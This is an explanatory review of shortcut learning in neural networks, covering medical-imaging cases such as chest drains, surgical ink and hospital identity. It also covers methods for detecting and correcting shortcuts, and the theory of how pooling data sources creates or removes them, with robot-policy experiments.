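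The optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into steps, can also affect the order in which a network learns patterns. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), ordinary gradient descent on a simplified network learns the strongest patterns first, whereas an idealised version of the newer Muon optimiser learns them all at the same speed. But Muon does not necessarily prevent shortcuts. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026), a network trained with Muon on the digits and vehicles still relied on the digits.

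Yunis then tried to force the network to learn a different feature. After training a small network, Yunis identified the three directions in each layer's weights to which the layer responded most strongly, then trained a new network from scratch with those directions blocked. Each further round blocked three more directions per layer. In the first round, swapping the digits made almost every answer wrong, and swapping the vehicles changed nothing. In later rounds, swapping the vehicles produced error rates above 60%. Errors on the ordinary test set also rose, because the later networks had to rely on a harder feature.

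Blocking directions did not help much with larger image networks. Ensembles built this way reached 30.4% accuracy on a new image task, compared with 29.8% for networks that differed only in their random starting points. Penalising each network for representing images in the same way as earlier networks raised accuracy to 35.7%. Neither that penalty nor several alternatives improved language models.

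### The same evidence, different odds

The experiments with digits and vehicles rest on the assumption that the core feature is enough to classify every example. Medical images, like the photographs of animals in fog, are often ambiguous, and when they are, even a perfectly trained model can predict more accurately by using the spurious feature.

Pneumothorax is a collection of air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. Suppose that 75% of the patients with a drain in the training data have a pneumothorax, compared with 25% of those without one. A model that can recognise drains will start from 3 to 1 odds of pneumothorax for patients with a drain and 1 to 3 for those without, then adjust the odds based on how the lungs look.

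| Patient | Starting odds | Evidence from the lungs | Predicted risk | Risk at equal prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 3 | halves the odds | 60% | 33% |
| Without a drain | 1/3 | doubles the odds | 40% | 67% |

The model ranks the patient with healthier-looking lungs as more likely to have a pneumothorax. Yet both predictions are calibrated to the training data, where 60% of patients like this one have the disease, compared with 40% of patients like the other. If the image evidence were strong enough to change the odds a thousandfold, the starting odds would hardly matter.

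Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, argue that shortcut learning is fundamentally a calibration problem of this kind. Their remedy is to recalibrate the model's output separately for patients with and without a drain, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. The conversion is simplest in odds, where a risk of 60% is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If a patient's group has prevalence $\pi_g$ and the common prevalence is $\pi^*$, then

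$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi^*/(1-\pi^*)}{\pi_g/(1-\pi_g)}$$

With $\pi^* = 0.5$, this turns the 60% and 40% in the table into 33% and 67%.

### Testing the prevalence account

Kina and Petersen used two public chest X-ray datasets, CheXpert and SIIM-ACR. CheXpert does not record whether a drain is present, so they trained a separate network to detect drains. This detector had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 images, and they kept only the X-rays on which it was most confident. They then selected images so that 75% of the training patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 25% of those without a pneumothorax. This left 2,307 training images from CheXpert and 8,460 from SIIM-ACR.

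Each test set had just 100 images, 25 for each combination of drain and disease. One AUROC covered the cases that fit the shortcut (diseased patients with a drain and healthy patients without one), and another covered the cases that conflict with it (diseased patients without a drain and healthy patients with one). To recalibrate, the researchers fitted a separate curve to each drain group's validation images, weighting diseased and healthy patients equally. They ran each experiment ten times.

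They tested a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, after training all of it on the X-rays. They also tested two medical foundation models, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, after training only a small classifier on top of each. The table gives the average AUROC on CheXpert before and after recalibration.

| Model | Cases that fit the shortcut | Conflicting cases |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.995 → 0.73 | 0.23 → 0.73 |
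| MedSigLIP | 0.89 → 0.76 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.90 → 0.73 | 0.64 → 0.89 |

Before recalibration, the DenseNet ranked most of the conflicting pairs the wrong way round. Recalibration corrected many of them but removed the benefit of the drain in the other cases. After recalibration, both foundation models ranked the conflicting cases better than the rest, which suggests that it overcorrected. On SIIM-ACR, the DenseNet's two scores started at 0.99 and 0.50, and recalibration balanced them better than any other method the researchers tried.

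Prevalence could account for a failure as severe as the DenseNet's. Suppose the lungs alone allow an AUROC of 0.73, the evidence from them is normally distributed, and the model combines it perfectly with starting odds of 3 to 1 or 1 to 3, depending on the shortcut. Its AUROC would then be about 0.99 on cases that fit the shortcut and 0.12 on cases that conflict with it. A model could therefore make the best possible use of the training data and still score worse than the DenseNet on conflicting cases.

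The test sets are small, so the exact figures are uncertain. With 25 diseased and 25 healthy patients, an AUROC of 0.73 has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.14. The rise from 0.23 is much larger than that, but differences of a few hundredths are too small to rank the methods reliably. The spread over ten runs reflects differences in training, because every run used the same test patients.

Recalibration also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. A hospital could record this or use a drain detector, whose mistakes would affect the predictions. Kina and Petersen also tested a penalty that needs drain labels only during training. It reduces the gap in average score between patients with and without a drain who have the same diagnosis. With MedImageInsight, the penalty gave an AUROC of 0.77 on the cases that fit the shortcut and 0.89 on the conflicting cases. Neither method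 can correct for a spurious feature that nobody has identified.

### Is the core feature missing or outweighed?

Kina and Petersen conclude that the DenseNet had learned diagnostic features but that its final classifier used them badly. A rising calibration curve can move one drain group's scores relative to the other's, but it cannot reorder patients within a group. If the network had recognised only the drain, its scores within each group would have been unrelated to the disease, and recalibration would have left the AUROC near 0.5. The network's output must therefore have contained some other information about the disease, which supports part of their conclusion.

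That information may have come from another spurious feature, such as other medical equipment in the image, rather than from the lungs. The results also do not show how much the drain held back learning, because the researchers did not report a DenseNet trained on data in which drains and disease were unrelated. The foundation models provide less evidence on this question because they had learned their features before Kina and Petersen trained the small classifiers.

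In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the core feature seems to have had almost no effect on the networks' output. Shuffling the vehicles barely changed the scores, so there would have been nothing for recalibration to recover. Yunis looked for traces of the vehicles inside the small networks by training a simple classifier on their middle layers. It identified the vehicle 65.1% of the time in networks from early rounds and 69.3% of the time in later ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Yunis cautioned that these figures were probably too high because the added classifier was large.

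The two results probably differ because of the data and the network's earlier training. A quarter of the X-rays were exceptions to the drain rule, so the DenseNet could keep reducing its loss by learning about the disease. It had also been pretrained on ordinary photographs, so it started with some visual features. With the digits and vehicles, the simple feature left no errors to correct. Retraining only a network's last layer can sometimes reduce its reliance on a shortcut, which also suggests that networks often still learn core features when the data contain exceptions.

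### What more data would change

On the prevalence account, a million more patients from the same hospital would only make the 60% and 40% risk estimates more precise. They would not correct the ranking, because the error comes from the difference in disease rate between patients with and without a drain. Suppose the developer adds an equal number of patients from a hospital where half of each group has a pneumothorax. The pooled disease rates become 62.5% and 37.5%, and the predicted risks for the two patients in the earlier table become 45% and 55%. The model now ranks them correctly, although it still uses the drain.

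The same kind of addition would not change which feature the model learns first in the logistic regression example. If half the new examples were exceptions, exceptions would make up 27.5% of the pooled data. The spurious feature's average product would fall from 2.7 to 1.35, still higher than the core feature's 1. However, the model would have many more errors left to correct after learning the spurious feature.

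Adding more data of the same kind could still affect which rule a model learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest total description of a rule and the labels it fails to predict. Suppose the core rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut that is right 95% of the time. Correcting the shortcut's mistakes takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the core rule gives the shorter total once there are more than about 35,000 examples. If the shortcut failed on 20% of examples, the threshold would be about 14,000. If it never failed, it would remain the shorter description however many examples there were. The theory also predicts that more data can sometimes do harm, by making a complicated but unreliable feature worth learning.

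Equal disease rates might not be enough either. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a model can perform worse on one group even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because that group's examples are harder for it to learn. A developer might therefore need more examples from that group than from the others.

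## Which shortcuts have been found in medical models, and how are they detected?

Spurious features in medical data usually come from treatment, from how hospitals collect images and records, or from patients' characteristics. Researchers documented the best-known cases between 2018 and 2022, mostly in chest X-rays. The models they studied are now old, but hospital data still contains the same features, and developers still look for them with the same kinds of tests.

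### Drains, ink and measuring marks

A chest drain on an X-ray usually means doctors have already found and treated a pneumothorax. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist reviewed its mistakes, noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain, and then labelled the drains in the test set. The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected patients already being treated. The network did worst on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

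The gap alone doesn't prove that the network used the drains, because patients with a drain might have had larger and more visible pneumothoraces. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) gives more direct evidence. Its models assigned higher probabilities of pneumothorax to patients with drains whether or not they had the condition, for both sexes and across datasets. Kina and Petersen's 2026 experiments showed that medical foundation models can rely on drains too, at least when the training data strengthen the link between drains and pneumothorax.

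Surgeons' ink has a similar effect on skin cancer detection. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without violet ink beside them. They tested a network approved in Europe as a medical device and trained on more than 120,000 images.

| Photographs | Moles wrongly flagged | Melanomas found | AUROC |
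|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 17 of 107 | 22 of 23 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 58 of 107 | 23 of 23 | 0.922 |
| With the ink cropped out | 3 of 107 | 23 of 23 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms, cutting specificity (the share of harmless moles correctly classified as harmless) from 84.1% to 45.8%. The AUROC fell much less because every lesion in the second set had ink, so the scores of both moles and melanomas rose. Cropping also removed the surrounding skin, which may be why the cropped photographs gave better results than the uncropped ones without ink.

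Shortcuts also occur in segmentation, where a model outlines an organ or lesion. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, trained a model on 3,775 ultrasound images from late pregnancy. Such images often include text and calipers, the marks that sonographers place to measure an organ. The researchers scored the model with the Dice coefficient, which is 100% when two outlines match exactly and 0% when they do not overlap. Digitally removing the marks lowered the average score from 77.0% to 70.9% for the fetal head, and from 93.8% to 91.8% for the thigh bone.

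Digital removal can itself leave traces, so Lin and colleagues also used 110 videos in which a sonographer froze the picture and then added the marks. The anatomy stayed the same, but the model's outline moved. For the cervix, the outlines from before and after the marks were added had a Dice coefficient of 82%, compared with 97% for a model trained on images without marks.

The same researchers found a shortcut that came from how people frame photographs. Skin lesions in a popular dataset are nearly always in the middle of the image, and a network trained on it failed to outline lesions near the edge. Position normally makes little difference to a convolutional network, but many such networks add a border of zeros around each image, which reveals where the edge is. Cropping the training images at random, so that lesions could appear anywhere, solved the problem.

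### Recognising the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Ranking patients only by whether they came from Mount Sinai or NIH predicted pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.861.

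A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on their combined test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone. Much of the combined score therefore came from telling the hospitals apart. On X-rays from Indiana, its AUROC was 0.815.

To isolate the effect of the hospital, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

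| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUROC at the same hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

A larger difference in prevalence raised the score at the original hospitals and lowered it in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so each of its scores has a margin of error of about 0.09. The pattern is more convincing than any single score, because Indiana's score fell whichever way prevalence was skewed from the balanced set.

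Another network, trained to recognise the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but there were clues across most of the image. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

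The same problem can occur within a single hospital. The networks perfectly separated portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, where pneumonia was less common. Zech and colleagues later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

### COVID-19 from two collections

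Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) describes how DeGrave, Janizek and Lee recreated this situation with 408 COVID-19 X-rays from publications and websites, plus the NIH collection. They built a second dataset from two collections in the same region of Spain, expecting it to contain fewer spurious features.

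DeGrave and colleagues report that models trained on either dataset had an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out images from that dataset, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other. Simpler networks had the same problem. The two datasets also defined a positive case differently. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labeled positive may have had normal-looking lungs. To test whether this explained the gap, the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

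They then swapped the left-right markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. The model's predicted probability of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient rose from about one in a million to 50%. Only about 4 in 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size raised it as much. The infected patient's probability stayed near 99%, so the model must also have been using other features.

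Some COVID-19 models did perform about as well on outside data as in internal tests. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task Using Chest X-ray* (2022) describes one with an AUROC of 0.82 internally and 0.79 to 0.82 on three outside datasets. In hindsight, an internal score of 0.99 was a reason for suspicion. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* traces some of the difference to the data. Detectors for image sharpness and contrast could separate infected from uninfected patients in COVIDx, a dataset put together by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other kinds of shortcuts.

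### Age, sex and race

Networks can also infer a patient's sex and age group from a chest X-ray. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) studied 1,296 hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The networks' AUROC was 0.96 for sex and above 0.90 for age group.

To test whether a diagnostic model would exploit this, the researchers trained one to detect heart failure on data in which the condition was unusually common among patients over 63. Its AUROC was 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.77) on test patients whose age was not linked to heart failure. They then trained a network to detect pneumonia on data in which age and diagnosis were unrelated, and retrained only its last layer on the skewed heart failure data. This raised the AUROC to 0.84 (0.73 to 0.92). The X-rays therefore contained useful evidence of heart failure that the first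 model had not used.

In 2022 Gichoya and colleagues reported that models can identify a patient's race from medical images, which raised the concern that diagnostic models might use race as a shortcut. But they measured how well models predict race, not any loss of diagnostic performance. A diagnostic network may have internal features that reveal race but have no weight in its final layer, so evidence of a shortcut has to show that the information about race affects the diagnosis.

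### Testing whether a model uses what it encodes

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, vary how strongly a model encodes an attribute and measure whether its fairness changes. In their main example, the model detects pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and the attribute is age.

The model has a shared network that extracts features from the X-ray, followed by one output for the diagnosis and another for age. During training, Brown and colleagues multiplied the gradient from the age output by a chosen factor before it reached the shared network. A positive factor makes the shared network encode age more strongly, and a negative factor removes information about age. With a factor of zero, the shared network learns only from the diagnosis. They trained 125 models, five for each of 25 factors.

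The researchers measured how strongly each model encoded age by freezing its shared network and training a new output to predict age from the network's features. For models trained only on the diagnosis, these predictions were off by an average of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years when guessing the average age for everyone and 6.4 years for a network trained directly on age. To measure unfairness, the researchers calculated how much each model's true and false positive rates changed with age. If models that encode age more strongly are consistently less fair, the test indicates a shortcut.

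In the original data, patients with an effusion were about 3 years older on average than those without one. The rank correlation between unfairness and the error in predicting age was −0.22, so models with more information about age tended to be slightly less fair. Brown and colleagues then removed some patients to widen the age gap to 11 years, and the correlation strengthened to −0.67. When they removed the gap instead, the correlation was no longer statistically significant. The biased data also raised the average AUROC from 0.882 to 0.901, so the less fair models would have scored higher on an in-distribution test.

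They also compared models that encoded age about equally strongly, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years in predicting it. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data and by 47% after training on the biased data. Measuring only how strongly the models encoded age would not have revealed this difference.

The same test gave evidence of a race shortcut in models that detect an enlarged heart. Models that encoded race more strongly tended to treat Black and White patients less equally (rank correlation 0.47). Some fairer models performed as well as the original model.

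Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than other patients, and a skin model's performance differed by up to 53% per decade of age. But changing how strongly the model encoded age had no statistically significant effect on fairness (rank correlation −0.18, p = 0.07), and Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut did not appear to cause the difference in performance. This result is weak evidence against a shortcut, because the correlation is close to the −0.22 that they counted as evidence of one for effusion.

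Shortcut testing requires a record of the attribute and many rounds of training. It also counts something as a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance. For example, a test based on age could miss a model's reliance on the type of scanner if the model fails equally often in every age group.

### What external and balanced tests miss

Like other stress tests, an external test exposes a shortcut only if the spurious feature is no longer linked to the diagnosis in the test data. Doctors in many hospitals treat pneumothorax with drains, so a model that relies on seeing a drain might do well at several hospitals and still miss pneumothorax in untreated patients. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both of their datasets. Their models scored lower on the other dataset, but even those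 scores may have depended partly on spurious features.

A model can score lower on external data without having used a shortcut, because hospitals may treat patients with milder disease or label images differently. For example, the labelling system for Mount Sinai counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which was a looser standard than at the other hospitals.

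A balanced test removes the suspected link between the shortcut and the diagnosis. If half the patients with a pneumothorax and half of those without one have a drain, a model that recognises only drains will have an AUROC of 0.5. Balancing also makes comparisons between groups fairer. *Slicing Through Bias* compares performance for men and women after giving both groups the same share of drains. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same mix of findings and labels for every demographic group, because otherwise a model can appear to work badly for a group that just has harder cases.

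Researchers can balance only the features they have recorded. A test with equal numbers of patients with and without drains might still contain larger pneumothoraces among those with drains. Selecting patients to fill every combination can also leave few cases in each, as it did in Kina and Petersen's tests, which had 25 patients per combination.

### What edits, maps and probes reveal

Editing an image can provide stronger evidence about one feature, because the patient and the disease stay the same. The photographs with and without ink are a particularly clean example, because the researchers changed the skin itself rather than the image. Digital edits need a control, such as DeGrave and colleagues' random patches, because a model might respond to any unnatural change. Editing is much harder when a feature is spread across the image, as the signs of a hospital were in Zech and colleagues'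 X-rays.

Saliency maps can help researchers choose what to edit. They colour each pixel according to how much it contributes to the model's output. In DeGrave and colleagues' study, the maps highlighted left-right markers, the corners of the image and the patient's shoulders. However, a map shows which pixels matter, but not why. A highlighted lung could mean that the model has found signs of disease or is responding to the contrast of the image.

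DeGrave and colleagues trained a generative network to make X-rays of uninfected patients look like those of infected patients, and the reverse. The network changed the density of the lungs, as the disease does, but it also changed the markers and the borders of the image. The diagnostic models reversed their predictions on the altered X-rays. This confirmed that the changes included features the models used, but the researchers still had to edit the markers separately to measure the markers' effect.

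Other methods examine a network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each image. Researchers commonly train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the hospital or a patient attribute from the embeddings. If the probe succeeds, the embeddings contain that information, but the network may not use it to make its predictions. A probe may also fail because it is too weak to extract information that is present.

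In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) benchmarked 13 automated shortcut detectors that work from embeddings. Three always reported a shortcut in artificial data that contained none. Four others never reported one in the artificial data, which lacked the information about training or predictions that they need. On CheXpert X-rays, 6 to 8 of the 13 detectors flagged sex as a shortcut, depending on the network. Without the three that always gave false alarms, the count was 3 to 5 out of 10. Requiring several detectors to agree reduced false alarms, but their agreement is still only evidence that the embedding encodes an attribute, not that the model uses it.

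### Finding a shortcut nobody suspects

Most of these tests require someone to suspect a particular feature. The radiologist in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' study found the drains by looking for patterns in the network's errors, but a reviewer can easily miss rare patterns. The researchers also tried an algorithm that groups images with similar features inside the network. In the group with the most errors, 17% of the pneumothoraces had a drain, compared with 84% in the group with the fewest. The algorithm did not separate the known subgroups well in X-rays of bones and joints.

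*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains why grouping can fail. During training, networks tend to discard variations that seem irrelevant to the task, so images that differ subtly in quality may not form a separate group even if the difference causes errors. Dividing patients by recorded attributes would also miss the difference, because hospitals don't record it.

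A model can make more errors on one group of cases without using a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a network that found 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones. The simplest explanation is that subtle fractures are harder to see.

### Estimating external performance without external data

In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) propose a way to estimate how far a model's score will drop at another hospital. They shuffle the pixels of every X-ray, the time points of every heart recording or the words and letters of every document. This destroys the anatomy or meaning but preserves overall properties, such as the proportion of dark pixels. They then train a new model on the shuffled data. If it does better than chance, those overall properties must be linked to the label.

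The estimate assumes that this part of the score will not carry over to another hospital:

$$P_{\text{est}} = P_{\text{source}} - P_{\text{shuffled}} + 0.5$$

Here $P_{\text{source}}$ is the ordinary model's AUROC on held-out data from its own source, $P_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the AUROC of the model trained on shuffled data, and 0.5 is the AUROC of guessing. The researchers tested the formula on data from 207,487 patients. The table gives some of their results. Small differences from the formula are due to rounding.

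| Training data | Own source | Shuffled | Estimate | Actual external AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays, tested on CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| CheXpert chest X-rays, tested on MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans for lung scarring | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart recordings (ECG) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
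| Discharge summaries | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

A language model trained to predict whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days showed a similar loss on the discharge summaries.

Across all the datasets, the usual internal AUROC was 0.20 too high on average. Ong Ly and colleagues report that their corrected estimate was within 4% on average, but overestimates and underestimates cancel out in that average. The average absolute error was about 0.05, and the estimate for heart recordings was 0.18 too low. For models trained on CheXpert alone, the usual internal AUROC was closer to the actual result than the corrected estimate was.

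The method can underestimate performance because shuffling may preserve genuine signs of disease. Models trained on shuffled data had an average AUROC of only 0.52 on shuffled external data, so little of what they had learned carried over, but the figure for heart recordings was 0.60, which may partly explain the poor estimate there. The method can also overestimate performance because it doesn't detect shortcuts that depend on shape or position and leave the overall mix of pixels unchanged. Training on shuffled data also reveals only what a model can learn from that mix, and the original model may have relied on it less or not at all.

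## In theory, when does data from more sources remove a shortcut?

DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 models could use the image collection as a shortcut because infected and uninfected patients came from different collections. Adding two more collections split the same way would not have removed the shortcut. Whether pooling removes it depends on which combinations of disease and image style the pooled data contain. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) calculated how strong a link pooling can create between two unrelated features. They studied robots, but the mathematics applies to any pooled data.

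### Two sources with nothing in common

Suppose one laboratory always films from the left as a robot picks up a cup, and another always films from the right as a robot picks up a spoon. The object is the core factor and the camera viewpoint is irrelevant, but in the pooled recordings the object can be identified from the viewpoint alone.

Xing and colleagues measured this link in bits. The entropy $H$ of a factor is the uncertainty about its value, so a factor with $k$ equally likely values has an entropy of $\log_2 k$ bits, or 3 bits for eight values. The mutual information $I(u,v)$ is the number of bits by which knowing the irrelevant factor $v$ reduces the uncertainty about the core factor $u$. The researchers normalised it:

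$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

This measure is 0 when the factors are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. They assumed two sources of equal size, with the factors independent of each other within each source. In the simplest case, the sources also share no values of either factor.

To identify the object in the pooled data, one has to learn which source the recording came from (1 bit) and then which of that source's objects it shows. The entropies are therefore

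$$H(u) = 1 + \frac{H(u_1)+H(u_2)}{2}, \qquad H(v) = 1 + \frac{H(v_1)+H(v_2)}{2}$$

where the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two sources. The viewpoint reveals the source, because no other source uses that viewpoint. It reveals nothing more, because object and viewpoint are independent within a source. The mutual information is therefore exactly 1 bit. If $C$ is the sum of the four within-source entropies, then

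$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2}{2 + C/2} = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

If each factor takes $k$ equally likely values in each source, $C$ is $4\log_2 k$ and the result is $1/(1+\log_2 k)$. That gives 1 for a single value, 0.5 for two values and 0.25 for eight.

By this measure, variety within each source weakens the link. But the mutual information before normalisation stays at 1 bit however large $k$ is, because either factor still identifies the source. The harm this causes depends on the task. With eight objects in each laboratory, the viewpoint only narrows 16 objects to eight, so a robot that relied on it alone would choose correctly one time in eight. In the COVID-19 data, the source matched the diagnosis, so the same bit was enough to determine the diagnosis. More varied patients in each collection would have lowered the normalised figure without making the shortcut any less accurate.

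Adding sources of this kind makes the link stronger. With $m$ equal sources that share no values, the same calculation gives

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{\log_2 m}{\log_2 m + \log_2 k}$$

For eight values per source, this is 0.25 with two sources, 0.5 with eight and 0.67 with 64.

### What overlap changes

If both laboratories film both objects equally often, the viewpoint no longer says anything about the object. For partial overlap, Xing and colleagues give an upper bound:

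$$\bar I(u,v) \le 1 - \frac{C}{C + (4 - O)}$$

$O$ is the sum of four shares. Two are the shares of each source's examples whose core value also occurs in the other source, and the other two are the same shares for the irrelevant factor. The bound equals the earlier formula when there is no overlap ($O = 0$) and is 0 when overlap is complete ($O = 4$).

The bound needs a condition that the paper does not state. Its proof treats shared values as contributing no information, which is correct only if each shared value is equally common in both sources. Suppose both laboratories use both objects and both viewpoints, but the first uses the cup and the left camera 90% of the time each, and the second uses them 10% of the time each. The bound is then 0, but the true normalised mutual information is about 0.32. Hospitals could have this problem if they have the same diseases and scanners in different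 proportions.

When shared values are equally common in both sources, the proof leads to an exact result:

$$I(u,v) = (1 - s_u)(1 - s_v)$$

Here $s_u$ is the share of examples whose core value occurs in both sources, and $s_v$ is the share whose irrelevant value does. Because the two terms are multiplied, complete overlap in either factor is enough to remove the link between them. Two hospitals with entirely different scanners would create no link between scanner and disease if they saw the same mix of disease. This fits Zech and colleagues' finding that equal prevalence at two easily recognised hospitals almost closed the gap between internal and external scores.

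### Robots that followed the camera

Large robot datasets have little overlap. Open X-Embodiment is a public collection of more than a million recorded robot episodes from datasets that many laboratories made independently. Xing and colleagues found that only 165 of its 182,158 task instructions appeared in more than one of the component datasets. They also tested three policies (models that turn camera images and instructions into movements) trained on this collection. When told in simulation to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task from a different component dataset.

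That collection differs from others in many ways, so the researchers ran controlled simulations. A robot arm had to put a bowl on a plate, and the instruction named the bowl's starting position. Each of two training sets had its own starting positions and range of camera viewpoints. In the test, the robot saw positions from one set through the viewpoints of the other.

The researchers tested a small policy that used only images, a larger one that also read instructions, and π0, a policy pretrained on large robot datasets. Widening the range of viewpoints within each training set, or moving the two ranges closer together, reduced all three policies' reliance on the shortcut. Success on the swapped pairings rose from zero. More starting positions per set helped the two policies that read instructions but not the image-only one. As the data became more varied, the policies stopped using the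 viewpoint as a shortcut before they began to complete the intended task.

More viewpoints could also do harm. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, the success rate of the larger instruction-reading policy fell to zero. This happened because the viewpoint then identified the task exactly. By the formulas, it carried 3.3 bits of information about the task, compared with 1 bit when ten tasks are split evenly between two viewpoints.

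The formulas do not explain why moving the viewpoint ranges closer together helps, since two ranges can be close and still share no values. To explain this, Xing and colleagues used a linear model like the earlier one in which larger features gain weight faster. In this model, doubling the distance between the sources on one factor roughly doubles the first change in that factor's weight. In Open X-Embodiment, instructions from different laboratories are fairly similar but the images are very different, which favours learning from the images.

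The researchers then tried the swap on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0 on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, filmed by the left camera, and 20 of putting a snack bag on the plate, filmed by the right camera. Both bags were on the table every time, so only the instruction should have determined which one to pick up. In the test, the robot received each instruction with the other camera's view. Human raters scored each attempt on video, giving 1 if the robot clearly followed the viewpoint, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous and 0 otherwise.

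| Training data | Success on swapped pairings | Average shortcut score |
|---|---|---|
| Original two sets | 20% | 0.6 |
| With a third object filmed by both cameras | 75% | 0 |
| With artificial images from the other camera's viewpoint | 55% | 0.15 |

The researchers ran ten trials per condition, so each row probably covers 20 trials. The rise from 20% to 75% is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 55% and 75% could be. Adding the third object also added demonstrations, which may account for some of the improvement.

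The third object appeared in both sets. If it made up half of each set, the mutual information between object and viewpoint would fall from 1 bit to 0.5. Adding this object did not rule out the shortcut, because the policy could still have fit every demonstration by following the instruction for the third object and the viewpoint for the other two. But since the policy now had to read the instruction at least some of the time, using it every time was probably the simpler rule to learn.

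### Looking for what stays the same

The theory above covers only links that pooling creates. It assumes that the core and irrelevant factors are independent within each source, but in medicine they often aren't. For example, chest drains accompany pneumothorax within a single hospital. Other research tries to find links within a source by comparing sources. It assumes that a spurious feature's relation to the label will vary between sources and a core feature's will not.

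*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this idea into a statistical test. For each subset of the measured features, the method predicts the outcome in every source and checks whether the regression weights and the spread of the errors are the same across sources. It keeps only the features that appear in every subset that passes. If the direct causes of the outcome have the same relation to it in all the sources, and each test has a 5% error rate, the method will include a feature that is not a direct cause at most 5% of the time.

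Adding sources can enlarge the set of causes that the method can identify in principle, but never shrink it. With a single source, the set is empty. Peters and colleagues also point out that merging sources shrinks the set, although the larger sample makes each test more powerful. A hospital consortium that pools its records without noting where each one came from therefore loses the information this method needs.

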